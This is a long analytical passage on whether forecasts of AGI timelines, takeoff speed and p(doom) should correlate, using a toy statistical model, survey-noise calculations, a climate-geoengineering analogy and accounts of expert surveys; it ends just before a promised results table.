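Someone replied that a slow takeoff also produces warning shots, which could lead to better governance and so reduce the pressure to rush. The commenter agreed that this would happen but tentatively doubted that it would outweigh the extra competition.

According to the same reply, neither "shorter timelines" nor "slower takeoff" is probably specific enough. For example, short timelines make it less likely that Chinese companies will lead, but this matters much more if the alternative is AGI in 30 years rather than ten. Slowing progress just before AI becomes very dangerous also helps much more than slowing it earlier.

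The argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also relies on the idea that time is most valuable during takeoff. If someone shares this view, their p(doom) should depend strongly on takeoff speed and less on timelines. For the commenter who chose long timelines and a fast takeoff, a faster takeoff should slightly lower p(doom), the opposite of the link Kokotajlo proposed.

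### Forecasts of risk at different speeds

A few forecasters have estimated risk separately for different amounts of time. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations. In the best one, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff, and Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7%. In the three intermediate ones, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, the leading company has two to nine months to spend on safety, or a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. In the worst, hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk, which Greenblatt puts at 75%.

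Time accounts for only part of the difference of 68 percentage points. Greenblatt's situations also differ in political will, and a world that agrees to take ten years would probably be more careful in other ways. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff only because AI research is difficult should therefore lower their estimate of the risk by less.

Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing, but puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if the world follows Plan A. The difference between his estimates also reflects changes other than extra time, such as making AI companies publish their research.

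METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to isolating speed in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. They asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

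METR also asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher probabilities when told to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, and their estimates rose by similar proportions.

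That still left the groups far apart. Suppose everyone believes the faster progress doubles the risk. An expert's estimate would rise by 18 percentage points, from 18% to 36%, but a superforecaster's would rise by only half a point, from 0.5% to 1%.

The experts expected faster progress and more extreme events than the superforecasters did, but the difference over speed doesn't explain most of the difference over events. If it did, the gap should have mostly closed once everyone assumed the same speed. The written explanations suggest another cause. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and they thought physical obstacles and human intervention would limit the effects.

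This fits Cotra's argument better than it first appears to. METR held the speed of AI progress fixed, while Cotra measures the speed of progress in physical technology. The superforecasters' doubts about physical obstacles mean that they were in effect expecting a slower takeoff in her sense. But the survey was small, its participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and it didn't ask about human extinction. It is more direct evidence for a link between speed and disruption than for one between speed and p(doom).

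### Where time makes little difference

How much p(doom) depends on time varies from person to person. Suppose that *f* is the probability that alignment fails even at the slowest pace the world could realistically manage, and *s* is the probability that it succeeds even at the fastest. If misalignment is the only danger, then

p(doom) with as much time as possible = *f*

p(doom) with as little time as possible = 1 − *s*

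largest possible effect of time = 1 − *s* − *f*

The table gives three invented forecasters.

| View of alignment | *f* | *s* | p(doom), slowest pace | p(doom), fastest pace | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost hopeless | 90% | 2% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Uncertain | 10% | 25% | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| Easy | 1% | 95% | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Changing your views on timelines or takeoff should change your p(doom) much only if you are uncertain how hard alignment is. Someone who considers alignment almost hopeless has a p(doom) of at least 90% even if AGI is decades away, while someone who considers it easy has a p(doom) of 5% or below even if AGI arrives next year and takeoff lasts a week. Greenblatt's estimates, which range from 7% to 75%, resemble the middle row.

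Some people think extra time before AGI would reduce risk but a slightly slower takeoff would do little. If AI can't safely help with alignment, human researchers may achieve almost nothing in a few extra months of takeoff, but several extra decades before AGI could be enough for them to solve the problem. Someone who believes this should have a p(doom) that depends heavily on timelines and hardly at all on whether takeoff lasts two months or a year.

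## How strong a correlation these links justify

The links between timelines, takeoff speed and risk differ in strength, and some of them pull in opposite directions. To see what correlation they add up to, it helps to put a number on each one. The small model below does this with numbers assumed for illustration, since nobody has measured them. It describes each forecaster's views with four quantities:

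- *D* is how difficult the forecaster thinks AGI is to build.
- *S* is the logarithm of the length of takeoff, so going from one year to two counts as much as going from five to ten.
- *T* is the logarithm of the time until AGI.
- *R* is the log-odds of doom, which is the logarithm of p(doom) / (1 − p(doom)).

Each quantity is the forecaster's distance from the group's average, in standard deviations, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Three equations connect them:

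*S* = *gD* + noise

*T* = *aD* − *cS* + noise

*R* = −*pT* − *qS* + noise

The noise in each equation stands for everything else that makes forecasters differ. It is unrelated to the other terms in the equation and just large enough to keep the variance at 1. The letters are the strengths of the links:

| Letter | Link | Assumed strength |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Harder AGI takes longer to arrive | 0.8 |
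| *g* | Harder AGI means a longer takeoff | 0.6 |
| *c* | A longer takeoff brings AGI sooner, because AI helps with research | 0.2 |
| *p* | More time before AGI lowers the risk | 0.2 |
| *q* | More time during takeoff lowers the risk | 0.4 |

If one standard deviation in takeoff length is a factor of three and *g* is 0.6, someone who rates AGI one standard deviation harder than average expects takeoff to last about twice as long as the average forecaster does.

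The model leaves out two links, but adjusting its existing terms can roughly account for them. *D* can include a weak feedback loop in AI research, because that also delays AGI and lengthens takeoff. A hardware overhang makes a late AGI take off faster, so it has much the same effect as a larger *c*.

### The correlations that follow

For quantities measured this way, the correlation is the average of their product. Multiplying the equation for *S* by *D* and averaging gives *g*, because *D* times itself averages 1 and the noise averages out. Multiplying the equation for *T* by *S* then gives

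correlation of *T* and *S* = *ag* − *c* = 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28

Short timelines therefore go with fast takeoff only if *ag* is greater than *c*. With these values of *a* and *g*, AI's help with research would cancel the correlation if *c* reached 0.48. The same method gives the two correlations with risk:

correlation of *R* and *T* = −*p* − *q* × 0.28 = −0.31

correlation of *R* and *S* = −*q* − *p* × 0.28 = −0.46

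When short timelines, fast takeoff and high risk are all scored as high values, the three correlations are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.46. About a third of the correlation between timelines and risk arises indirectly, because people with short timelines also tend to expect a fast takeoff.

Even the strongest of the three is a poor guide to any one person's views. Suppose the average forecaster expects a three-year takeoff and has a p(doom) of 10%, and one standard deviation is a factor of three in takeoff length and a factor of ten in the odds of doom. Then the best guess for the p(doom) of someone who expects a one-year takeoff is 24%. But if the answers follow a bell curve, about a third of such people would have a p(doom) below 4% or above 71%.

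### What people disagree about

Now suppose that everyone in the group agrees on how difficult AGI is, but they still disagree about takeoff and timelines for other reasons. Difficulty can no longer make their answers move together, so only AI's help with research links timelines to takeoff. The variance of *S* falls to 1 − *g*², or 0.64, and the variance of *T* falls to 0.54. The average product of *S* and *T* is −*c* × 0.64, or −0.128, so

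correlation of *T* and *S* = −0.128 / √(0.64 × 0.54) = −0.22

The next table counts the alarming answers as high.

| | People also disagree about difficulty | People agree about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines and fast takeoff | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Short timelines and high p(doom) | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Fast takeoff and high p(doom) | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Forecasters in both columns believe in the same causal links, with the same strengths. Yet a survey would find that short timelines go with fast takeoff in one group and with slow takeoff in the other. In the second group, the correlation between timelines and risk almost disappears, because people with short timelines tend to expect a slower takeoff, which lowers their estimate of the risk.

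The correlation rises if people disagree more about difficulty. Doubling the spread of *D* without changing the noise or the strength of the links raises the correlation between timelines and takeoff from 0.28 to 0.67. Anyone who claims that these views should be correlated therefore needs to specify which group of people they mean.

### Noisy answers

The model describes what forecasters believe, but a survey records what they write down. Someone who has never thought much about takeoff might answer three years today and eight years next week. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from people's real views. If the errors are random, it is also the correlation a researcher would find by asking the same people twice before any of them changed their mind. Random errors shrink every correlation:

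observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one question × reliability of the other)

If both reliabilities are 0.6, the square root is also 0.6, and a true correlation of 0.28 looks like 0.17.

Some evidence suggests that answers about AGI are noisy. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI researchers in 2019 about when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. Some participants estimated how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others estimated how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The second group's timelines were about 43% shorter. (The paper says 57%, but that reads a logarithmic coefficient of −0.57 as a percentage.) A 2016 survey found a similar effect.

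The dates also did not predict the same people's forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI that folds laundry or writes a bestselling novel. Among 266 respondents, those who expected a 10% longer wait for human-level AI expected, on average, only about a 0.6% longer wait for the milestones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noise could explain this, or progress on tasks like laundry may be weak evidence of when AI will be able to do everything.

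*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which describes a 2023 survey, shows a similar problem. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that unaided machines could outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain unless many answers depended on the wording.

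Nobody knows whether 0.6 is the right reliability. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people who had also taken part in 2016, and data of this kind could be used to estimate it. But with so few people, a measured reliability of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75, and some of them will have genuinely changed their minds in three years.

Weak correlations need large surveys. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that exists, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If *r* is the observed correlation, then

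people needed ≈ 3 + 7.85 / *z*², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

| | True correlation | Observed, if reliabilities are 0.6 | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines and fast takeoff | 0.28 | 0.17 | about 275 |
| Short timelines and high p(doom) | 0.31 | 0.19 | about 220 |
| Fast takeoff and high p(doom) | 0.46 | 0.27 | about 100 |

Without noise, about 100 people would be enough for the first row. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists surveys with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all more than 275. But participants in long surveys often get only some of the questions. If a quarter of them answer both questions in a pair, that leaves about 185 people from the 2022 survey, which is fewer than 275, and about 395 from the 2024 survey.

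A survey of 18 people, the size of METR's pilot, can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62. If the measure of each view has a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect correlation between the views would appear as 0.6, so finding no correlation in such a small group is almost no evidence against a link.

### Differing definitions of AGI

Differing definitions of AGI can push the correlation between timelines and takeoff either way, depending on whether takeoff starts or ends at AGI.

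If takeoff starts there, as Bostrom's does, a stricter definition moves years from takeoff to timelines, which pushes the correlation down.

If takeoff ends at human-level AI, as Davidson's does, a stricter definition of human-level AI adds years to both the timeline and the takeoff, which pushes the correlation up. Davidson explains in his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that he chose this period because he thought the bigger crux was how long AI would take to reach human level once it was already having a huge impact.

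The table shows how large these effects can be. It uses years instead of logarithms. It assumes that forecasts have a standard deviation of ten years for timelines and three years for takeoff, and that people's choice of definition is unrelated to their other views.

| Standard deviation of the shift in AGI's date due to definitions | Takeoff starts at AGI | Takeoff ends at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
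| 2 years | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 3 years | −0.01 | 0.39 |

If the choice of definition moves the date of AGI by a few years, it can hide the whole correlation or make it look much stronger. A survey can avoid most of this distortion by describing the milestones at the start and end of the takeoff without using the word AGI.

### Who takes part

Few surveys reach a random sample of people who have views on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who attend events about AI risk probably lean the other way. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a Harvard audience put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50% before the event. The median among 1,321 AI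 researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Some of the gap may exist because the audience chose to attend, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

Selection affects correlations in several ways:

- **A group with similar views shows weaker correlations.** If forecasters at one organisation differ only half as much about takeoff as people in general do, the correlation between fast takeoff and high p(doom) falls from 0.46 to 0.25.
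- **Combining two groups can create a correlation.** Suppose a survey pools equal numbers of worried event-goers and unworried researchers. If the groups' averages are two standard deviations apart on both takeoff and p(doom), the pooled correlation is 0.5 even if there is no correlation within either group.
- **Selecting people for their overall alarm can reverse a correlation.** Suppose people join a forum on AI risk only if their views on timelines and takeoff, added together, are more alarming than average. A member with long timelines must then expect a fast takeoff, or they wouldn't have joined. This turns a correlation of 0.28 in the wider population into about −0.2 on the forum.

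A researcher can check whether pooling groups changes the correlation by calculating it separately within each group. Selection bias is harder to correct, because the survey has no data on the people who didn't take it.

### Probabilities near 0 or 1

A rise in p(doom) from 1% to 2% doubles the risk but looks trivial on a percentage scale. A correlation calculated from percentages therefore depends mostly on people with moderate or high estimates. The model uses log-odds to avoid this, but an answer of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. Such answers are common. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 11% of respondents gave zero probability to human-level AI having a neutral or bad outcome.

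An analyst who wants to keep the people who answered zero has to replace their zeros with a small positive number. Replacing them with 1% gives log-odds of −4.6, while 0.01% gives −9.2. That gap is almost twice the gap between a p(doom) of 1% and one of 10%, so this arbitrary choice alone could change the correlation. Correlating the answers' ranks instead solves this problem, because a zero ranks lowest whatever number replaces it.

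People whose p(doom) is near 0% or 100% may also respond less to timing, even when the change is measured in log-odds. Having as little time as possible might raise p(doom) from 90% to 98% for someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless, and from 10% to 75% for someone who is uncertain. The log-odds would then rise by 1.7 for the first and 3.3 for the second, so *p* and *q* would be about half as large in a group where everyone thinks alignment is almost hopeless. If their answers were as spread out as before, the correlations with p(doom) would also halve, to 0.16 for timelines and 0.23 for takeoff.

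### What it would take to reach 0.7

A fair reading of Kokotajlo's "heavily correlated" is 0.7, where each forecast accounts for about half of the variation in another.

For timelines and takeoff, *ag* − *c* would have to be 0.7. If *c* stays at 0.2, an *a* of 1.04 and a *g* of 0.87 would be enough. Difficulty would then account for about three quarters of the disagreement on each topic. With the original numbers, it accounts for 46% of the disagreement about timelines and 36% of the disagreement about takeoff.

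Davidson's simulation suggests that *g* is lower than 0.87. Cutting the training requirement by five orders of magnitude shortened the median takeoff by only about half a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. So *g* is about 0.5 if forecasters' estimates of difficulty have a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and lower if they differ less. This estimate is rough, because real forecasters may disagree about takeoff more or less than the runs of one simulation do.

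A correlation near 0.7 is plausible in a group that disagrees mainly about how difficult AGI is to build. This could describe people who all expect scaling to lead to AGI, if some of them think it needs ten times more effective compute and others think it needs ten billion times more. A correlation that high is less plausible across the whole field, which also includes people who expect late AGI and a fast takeoff because they think AGI needs a new idea.

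If the correlation between each pair of p(doom), timelines and takeoff were 0.7, *p* and *q* would each have to be about 0.41. Timelines and takeoff would then account for 58% of the disagreement about p(doom), compared with 24% in the original model, leaving only 42% for everything else, including how hard alignment is, how careful companies will be and whether governments will step in. In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters still disagreed enormously about disruptive events short of extinction when told to assume the same rate of AI progress, which suggests that 42% is too little, at least for such events.

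The assumed strengths could be too high or too low. If *a* is between 0.6 and 0.9, *g* between 0.3 and 0.7, and *c* between 0.1 and 0.4, the correlation between timelines and takeoff could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.53. The arguments about difficulty point to a positive correlation, and about 0.3 seems reasonable for a varied group of forecasters. The case for a correlation between takeoff and p(doom) is stronger, and 0.4 or 0.5 wouldn't be surprising. Kokotajlo was right to expect correlations, but the links don't justify calling them heavy in general.

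Noise in people's answers also limits the correlation that surveys should find. If the answers to each question have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.42, and even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.7 would therefore mean that the errors in people's answers were correlated too, for instance because the same mood or the same unusual definition of AGI had influenced both answers.

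## Whether a general pessimism explains the pattern

A general mood could produce the same correlations as the causal links. Suppose each answer depends partly on how pessimistic a person is overall, and otherwise only on things specific to that question. Then

correlation between two answers = (correlation of the first with pessimism) × (correlation of the second with pessimism)

If pessimism has a correlation of 0.43 with short timelines, 0.65 with fast takeoff and 0.71 with high p(doom), then short timelines will correlate with fast takeoff at 0.28 and with high p(doom) at 0.31, and fast takeoff will correlate with high p(doom) at 0.46. The causal links produced the same three correlations at the strengths assumed earlier. A survey of only the three forecasts therefore can't show which explanation is right.

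### The survey of climate experts

Heninger got the idea from a survey about geoengineering. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) reports the answers of roughly 510 climate negotiators and 213 climate scientists, collected in or around 2015. Geoengineering here mainly meant reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The experts were asked whether it belongs in climate negotiations and deserves more research money, and whether they would favour using it on a large scale in an emergency.

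The table shows how much, in percentage points, each of two pessimistic beliefs changed the probability that an expert supported geoengineering. Each figure holds the other belief fixed, along with factors such as age, employer and confidence in countries' climate pledges.

| Expert expects very negative effects | Include in negotiations | More research money | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
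| On the world | −16 | −19 | −9 |
| On their home country | +11 | +25 | +11 |

Experts with less confidence in countries' pledges also supported geoengineering less. In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg writes that she and Zitzelsberger, like Heninger, had expected the opposite. Only the second row of the table matched their expectations.

That row is a problem for Heninger's guess. If experts answered from an overall mood, those who expected severe damage at home should also have been less supportive, but they were more supportive, so mood can't be the whole explanation. The survey also measured whether experts favoured geoengineering, not how well they thought it would work, so it doesn't show pessimism spreading from one forecast to another. And the result in the first row comes mainly from the negotiators. Among the scientists alone (about 115 to 130 in each calculation), the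 effect of expecting severe global damage wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

Readers of Heninger's post suggested other explanations. One thought that experts who worry about climate change usually have a preferred remedy, such as cutting emissions, and see the expected damage as a reason to adopt it. Geoengineering competes with that remedy, because the better geoengineering works, the less important it is to cut emissions. Another reader objected that no single policy can solve climate change, so the remedies should complement each other. The first replied that the same reasoning would apply if the preferred remedy were a package of policies.

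The academic debate offers some support for the idea of competition. *Determining our climate policy future* lists arguments against geoengineering, including the worry that relying on it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Someone who already doubts that countries will keep their promises has more reason to worry about this. But in Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's data, experts who attached more importance to emissions targets, adaptation and other conventional topics were also much more likely to want geoengineering in the negotiations. This is evidence against competition, although some people may rate everything as important.

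Two other readers offered less charitable explanations. One suspected that scientists oppose geoengineering more strongly the more plausible they find it, because a working remedy would reduce the pressure on governments, though the reader labelled this comment about 30% sophistry. Another thought that many people see climate change as a punishment for greed, which human ingenuity shouldn't be able to escape. A third thought the pessimists were realistic, since they could see how bad the crisis was and that no form of geoengineering would be ready for decades.

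### Three biases that could link unrelated answers

Heninger compares the general factor of doom to the halo effect, in which one good or bad belief about a person or brand leads people to believe other good or bad things about it. Someone who is convinced that AI is very hard to align might form a bad impression of AI in general and then expect AGI soon, although the difficulty of aligning AI is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

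Mood affiliation means judging an argument by the mood it creates around an issue instead of on its merits. Evidence for a slow takeoff sounds reassuring, so a worried person may resist it for seeming to play down the danger, while someone tired of warnings about AI may accept it too easily. Both would end up with a takeoff forecast that matches their p(doom), even if neither had considered how the two are connected.

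A third bias, suspicious convergence, is mainly about conclusions that stay the same when the reasons for them change. Suppose someone wants to pause AI development because they expect a fast takeoff. Later they expect a slow one but still want a pause, now because a slow takeoff gives companies more time to compete. Either argument might be sound, but it is suspicious that both lead to the same policy. If people choose their answers to support a policy, supporters and opponents of a pause will give different sets of answers, so answers to different questions will correlate.

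This last bias should affect views on governance differently from general pessimism. A pessimist should doubt that governments can control AI, whereas someone arguing for a pause has a reason to believe that they can. The two governance questions on Heninger's list could therefore help distinguish pessimism from advocacy.

Heninger thought the general factor of doom feels less emotional than these biases, because people have detailed arguments for why the future will be very bad or very good. He suggested testing such arguments by randomly choosing a pessimistic or optimistic answer to each of his nine questions, then trying to describe a plausible future that fits all nine answers. If most of the 512 possible combinations turn out to be plausible, it would be odd for people's views to cluster around the two extremes.

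Mood probably influences forecasts most where there is least evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of p(doom) "launder vague intuitions and fears". Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate much of the risk from asteroids, but AI has no comparable record or theory. People who forecast timelines can at least extrapolate trends in computation and test scores. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, pessimism should affect estimates of p(doom) more than estimates of timelines.

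### Copying and self-selection

Views can also cluster because people copy them from the same sources. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few people who state their timelines have worked them out themselves, and that everyone's knowledge may come from the same ten or so people. If so, people who hear the same date from many others will mistake repetition for independent evidence. He thought the same might be true of p(doom).

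In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about who they defer to on timelines. They named Cotra and themselves each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions.

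The reported number of people who rely on their own judgement may be too high. In a comment on *Deference on AI timelines*, which reported the results, one person admitted that even their supposedly independent view was largely shaped by hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. A commenter on Clarke's post explained that someone can hear technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away and believe they are weighing those reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. They may also never hear the counterarguments.

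Copying forecasts can create a correlation by chance. Suppose everyone takes both their timeline and their takeoff forecast from one of ten forecasters, each with the same number of followers. Even if the two forecasts are generally unrelated, the correlation among just ten people will typically be about 0.33 above or below zero. A survey of 1,000 followers would reproduce that correlation and make it look highly statistically significant.

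Copying doesn't necessarily spread pessimism. Kokotajlo has argued that people in his community would have shorter timelines on average if they copied each other less. Copying also doesn't rule out causal links. If the ten forecasters connect timelines to takeoff for good reasons, the correlation between their followers' views will be justified too, even though the followers don't understand why.

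The 2022 survey asked only about timelines, so it can't show whether people adopt all three forecasts from the same person. But some people consider one forecaster's views together. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else and developed many of the original arguments, but counters that he has made a series of dramatic, seemingly overconfident predictions about both timelines and risks. Readers who judge a forecaster's overall record this way may accept or reject several views at once.

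Self-selection also affects who gets surveyed. Someone who thinks AI could soon kill everyone has a strong reason to work on AI safety, while someone who considers the risk negligible will probably work on something else and not be surveyed. This can strengthen, weaken or reverse a correlation, depending on how the selection works, even if nobody's judgement is biased.

The best evidence on selection comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but hardly changed their views. This fits the idea that worried people become specialists,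 but specialists may also be more worried because they know more, perhaps including things that are hard to convey to outsiders.

### When one belief explains many others

Richard Korzekwa, who commented on Heninger's post, thought that much of the clustering is explained by a single picture of AGI, in which current research leads to AGI by default and with relatively little warning. This picture implies short timelines and a fast takeoff. The suddenness would also make alignment harder, failure on the first attempt more serious and coordination more difficult. Korzekwa considered the picture fairly likely.

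But he knew more pessimistic people, who thought that institutions could not coordinate even with plenty of warning and that only a superintelligence could change the world's course much. Korzekwa, the commenter who listed the four pessimistic beliefs about warning shots, investment in AGI, narrow AI and the price of computing power, thought that none of them follows from a sudden AGI. The idea that everything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, might explain some of them, but he still doubted that it justified strong correlations.

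Some of these four beliefs are less useful for detecting bias because they could reasonably correlate with views on timelines or takeoff. Falling computing prices should bring AGI sooner. The belief that narrow AI has no strategic importance is close to the usual description of a fast takeoff, in which weaker AI systems matter little before AGI arrives. Comparing the beliefs with each other is a better test. Whether governments react to a warning shot has no obvious connection with the future price of computing power, so a strong correlation between beliefs about the two would be hard to justify.

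Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, went further than Korzekwa and thought that answers to most of Heninger's questions should correlate. He argued that the questions are different ways of asking about the same underlying model, and that having many separate arguments doesn't make every combination of answers coherent. He also argued that a community that is good at finding the truth should come to agree on most questions, with only a few still in real dispute.

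Gao then answered the nine questions himself. He leaned towards short timelines and a fast takeoff, expected AI to be hard to correct, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But three of his answers were fairly optimistic: he didn't think it would be hard to teach an AI values, he expected simple failures to come before catastrophic ones, and he thought good governance was relatively easy to design. This mix doesn't seem to come from a general pessimism. Yet he gave a reason why each piece of good news would hardly help. For example, he didn't expect people to learn enough from the simple failures. Such reasons could come from a detailed model or from a pessimist explaining away good news, and we can't tell which from one person's answers.

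Nate Soares has argued that there is a general factor in the world itself, which is humanity's competence. He thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive AGI. Researchers must solve alignment in time, the leading company must recognise real solutions and act on warning signs, and governments must not get in the way. One could object that multiplying the probabilities of these successes makes survival look too unlikely, because they aren't independent. Soares agrees that they are correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others.

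Suppose ten things must go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten go right is about 0.1%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each has a 95% chance, and that otherwise each has a 45% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all ten go right is now about 6%, or about 60 times as high. However long the list of problems gets, the chance of survival is at least the chance that humanity is competent enough to solve them all.

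Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity is unlikely to be that competent. He points to the US government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private tests. Heninger, by contrast, found that he had been too pessimistic about how quickly scientists could design a COVID-19 vaccine, which took two days, and too optimistic about public health agencies. He expects other crises to be surprisingly bad in some ways and surprisingly manageable in others, which would make a single measure of competence a poor guide to any particular problem.

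Soares's argument can justify correlations among answers about governance, corporate caution and warning shots, including some that Korzekwa found hard to explain. It gives much less reason to link any of them to short timelines, since an incompetent world should, if anything, take longer to build AGI.

Soares also describes a pattern that a general factor of doom wouldn't predict, in which people are pessimistic about their own field but optimistic about another. In his experience, technical researchers know that alignment research is in a bad state but imagine that policy is in good hands, while people in policy know that policy is in a bad state but imagine that alignment research is in good hands. This is only an impression, but researchers could check it by asking both groups about both fields.

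### How to tell the explanations apart

Heninger proposed testing for a general factor with questions that all concern doom but aren't obviously connected. For climate change, he suggested asking how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. Three of these questions specify the physical change, so someone who expects more warming than others has no reason to give a more pessimistic answer about the monsoon.

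A similar set of questions for AI could include how likely governments are to pass new laws within a year of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and how much cheaper computing power will be in 2035. Some should also be about the probability of good news, to distinguish pessimists from people who give high probabilities to everything.

A second test is whether timelines and takeoff views still correlate among people who agree about how hard AGI is to build. The correlation should disappear, or even reverse, if it comes from disagreement about difficulty, but should mostly remain if it comes from general pessimism. Researchers can compare people with similar views on difficulty, or ask everyone to assume the same training requirement when making their forecasts.

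The table compares the two explanations using the correlations assumed above. It also uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between pessimism and thinking AGI is easy to build, and the same correlation between pessimism and an unrelated pessimistic belief.

| Correlation | Causal links only | General pessimism only |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines and fast takeoff | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| The same, among people who agree about difficulty | −0.22 | 0.23 |
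| Fast takeoff and an unrelated pessimistic belief | 0 | 0.32 |

Noisy answers make both tests harder. If every question has a reliability of 0.6, the figures in the second row become about 0.02 and 0.15, because researchers can no longer tell exactly who agrees about difficulty. The figures in the last row become 0 and 0.19. Researchers would need about 500 people to reliably distinguish the first pair but only about 200 for the second, so asking unrelated questions is the more practical test.

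A positive result wouldn't prove that mood is responsible, because followers who copy all of a forecaster's views also copy the unrelated ones. If respondents took Clarke's advice and stated whom they defer to, researchers could check whether the correlation is just as strong among people who follow the same forecaster. If it is, copying can't explain it. Soares's argument also means that at least one of the questions should have nothing to do with human competence.

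The Forecasting Research Institute has run something close to the second test. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project in which people concerned about AI and sceptics tried to find out why they disagreed. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The project identified near-term events that might change people's minds, but the organisers expected one of the most important to close only about one point of the gap. This suggests no single near-term question accounts for much of the disagreement.

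The same project also found evidence against a simple split between optimists and pessimists. Both groups estimated how likely AI is to do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, by causing a major decline in population, very low well-being or extinction. The median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. If the sceptics were just optimistic about AI, they should have given a much lower figure. The two groups seem to disagree more about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe, and how extreme it would be, than about whether AI is dangerous.

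## What surveys of experts show

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, as Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered the second question called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie reported the answers to the two questions separately, so the results don't show whether the scientists who saw a serious risk also expected human-level computers soon.

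In later surveys, several teams have asked the same people about timelines, takeoff and risk, but apparently none has published how the three answers correlate either. Their reports give the median answer to each question, which can't show whether the people with short timelines also expect a fast takeoff. The available evidence consists of comparisons between groups, one informal check of survey data, and some correlations between related opinions.

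### Surveys that covered all three forecasts

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. Their milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. After a first question about which research approaches might contribute most to it, they asked about all three forecasts:

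- **Timelines.** By what year is the milestone 10%, 50% and 90% likely, if nothing seriously disrupts scientific work?
- **Takeoff.** Once AI has reached the milestone, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30 years?
- **Risk.** How likely is each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)"?

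The table gives the results for each group. The last column shows averages and the other forecasts are medians.

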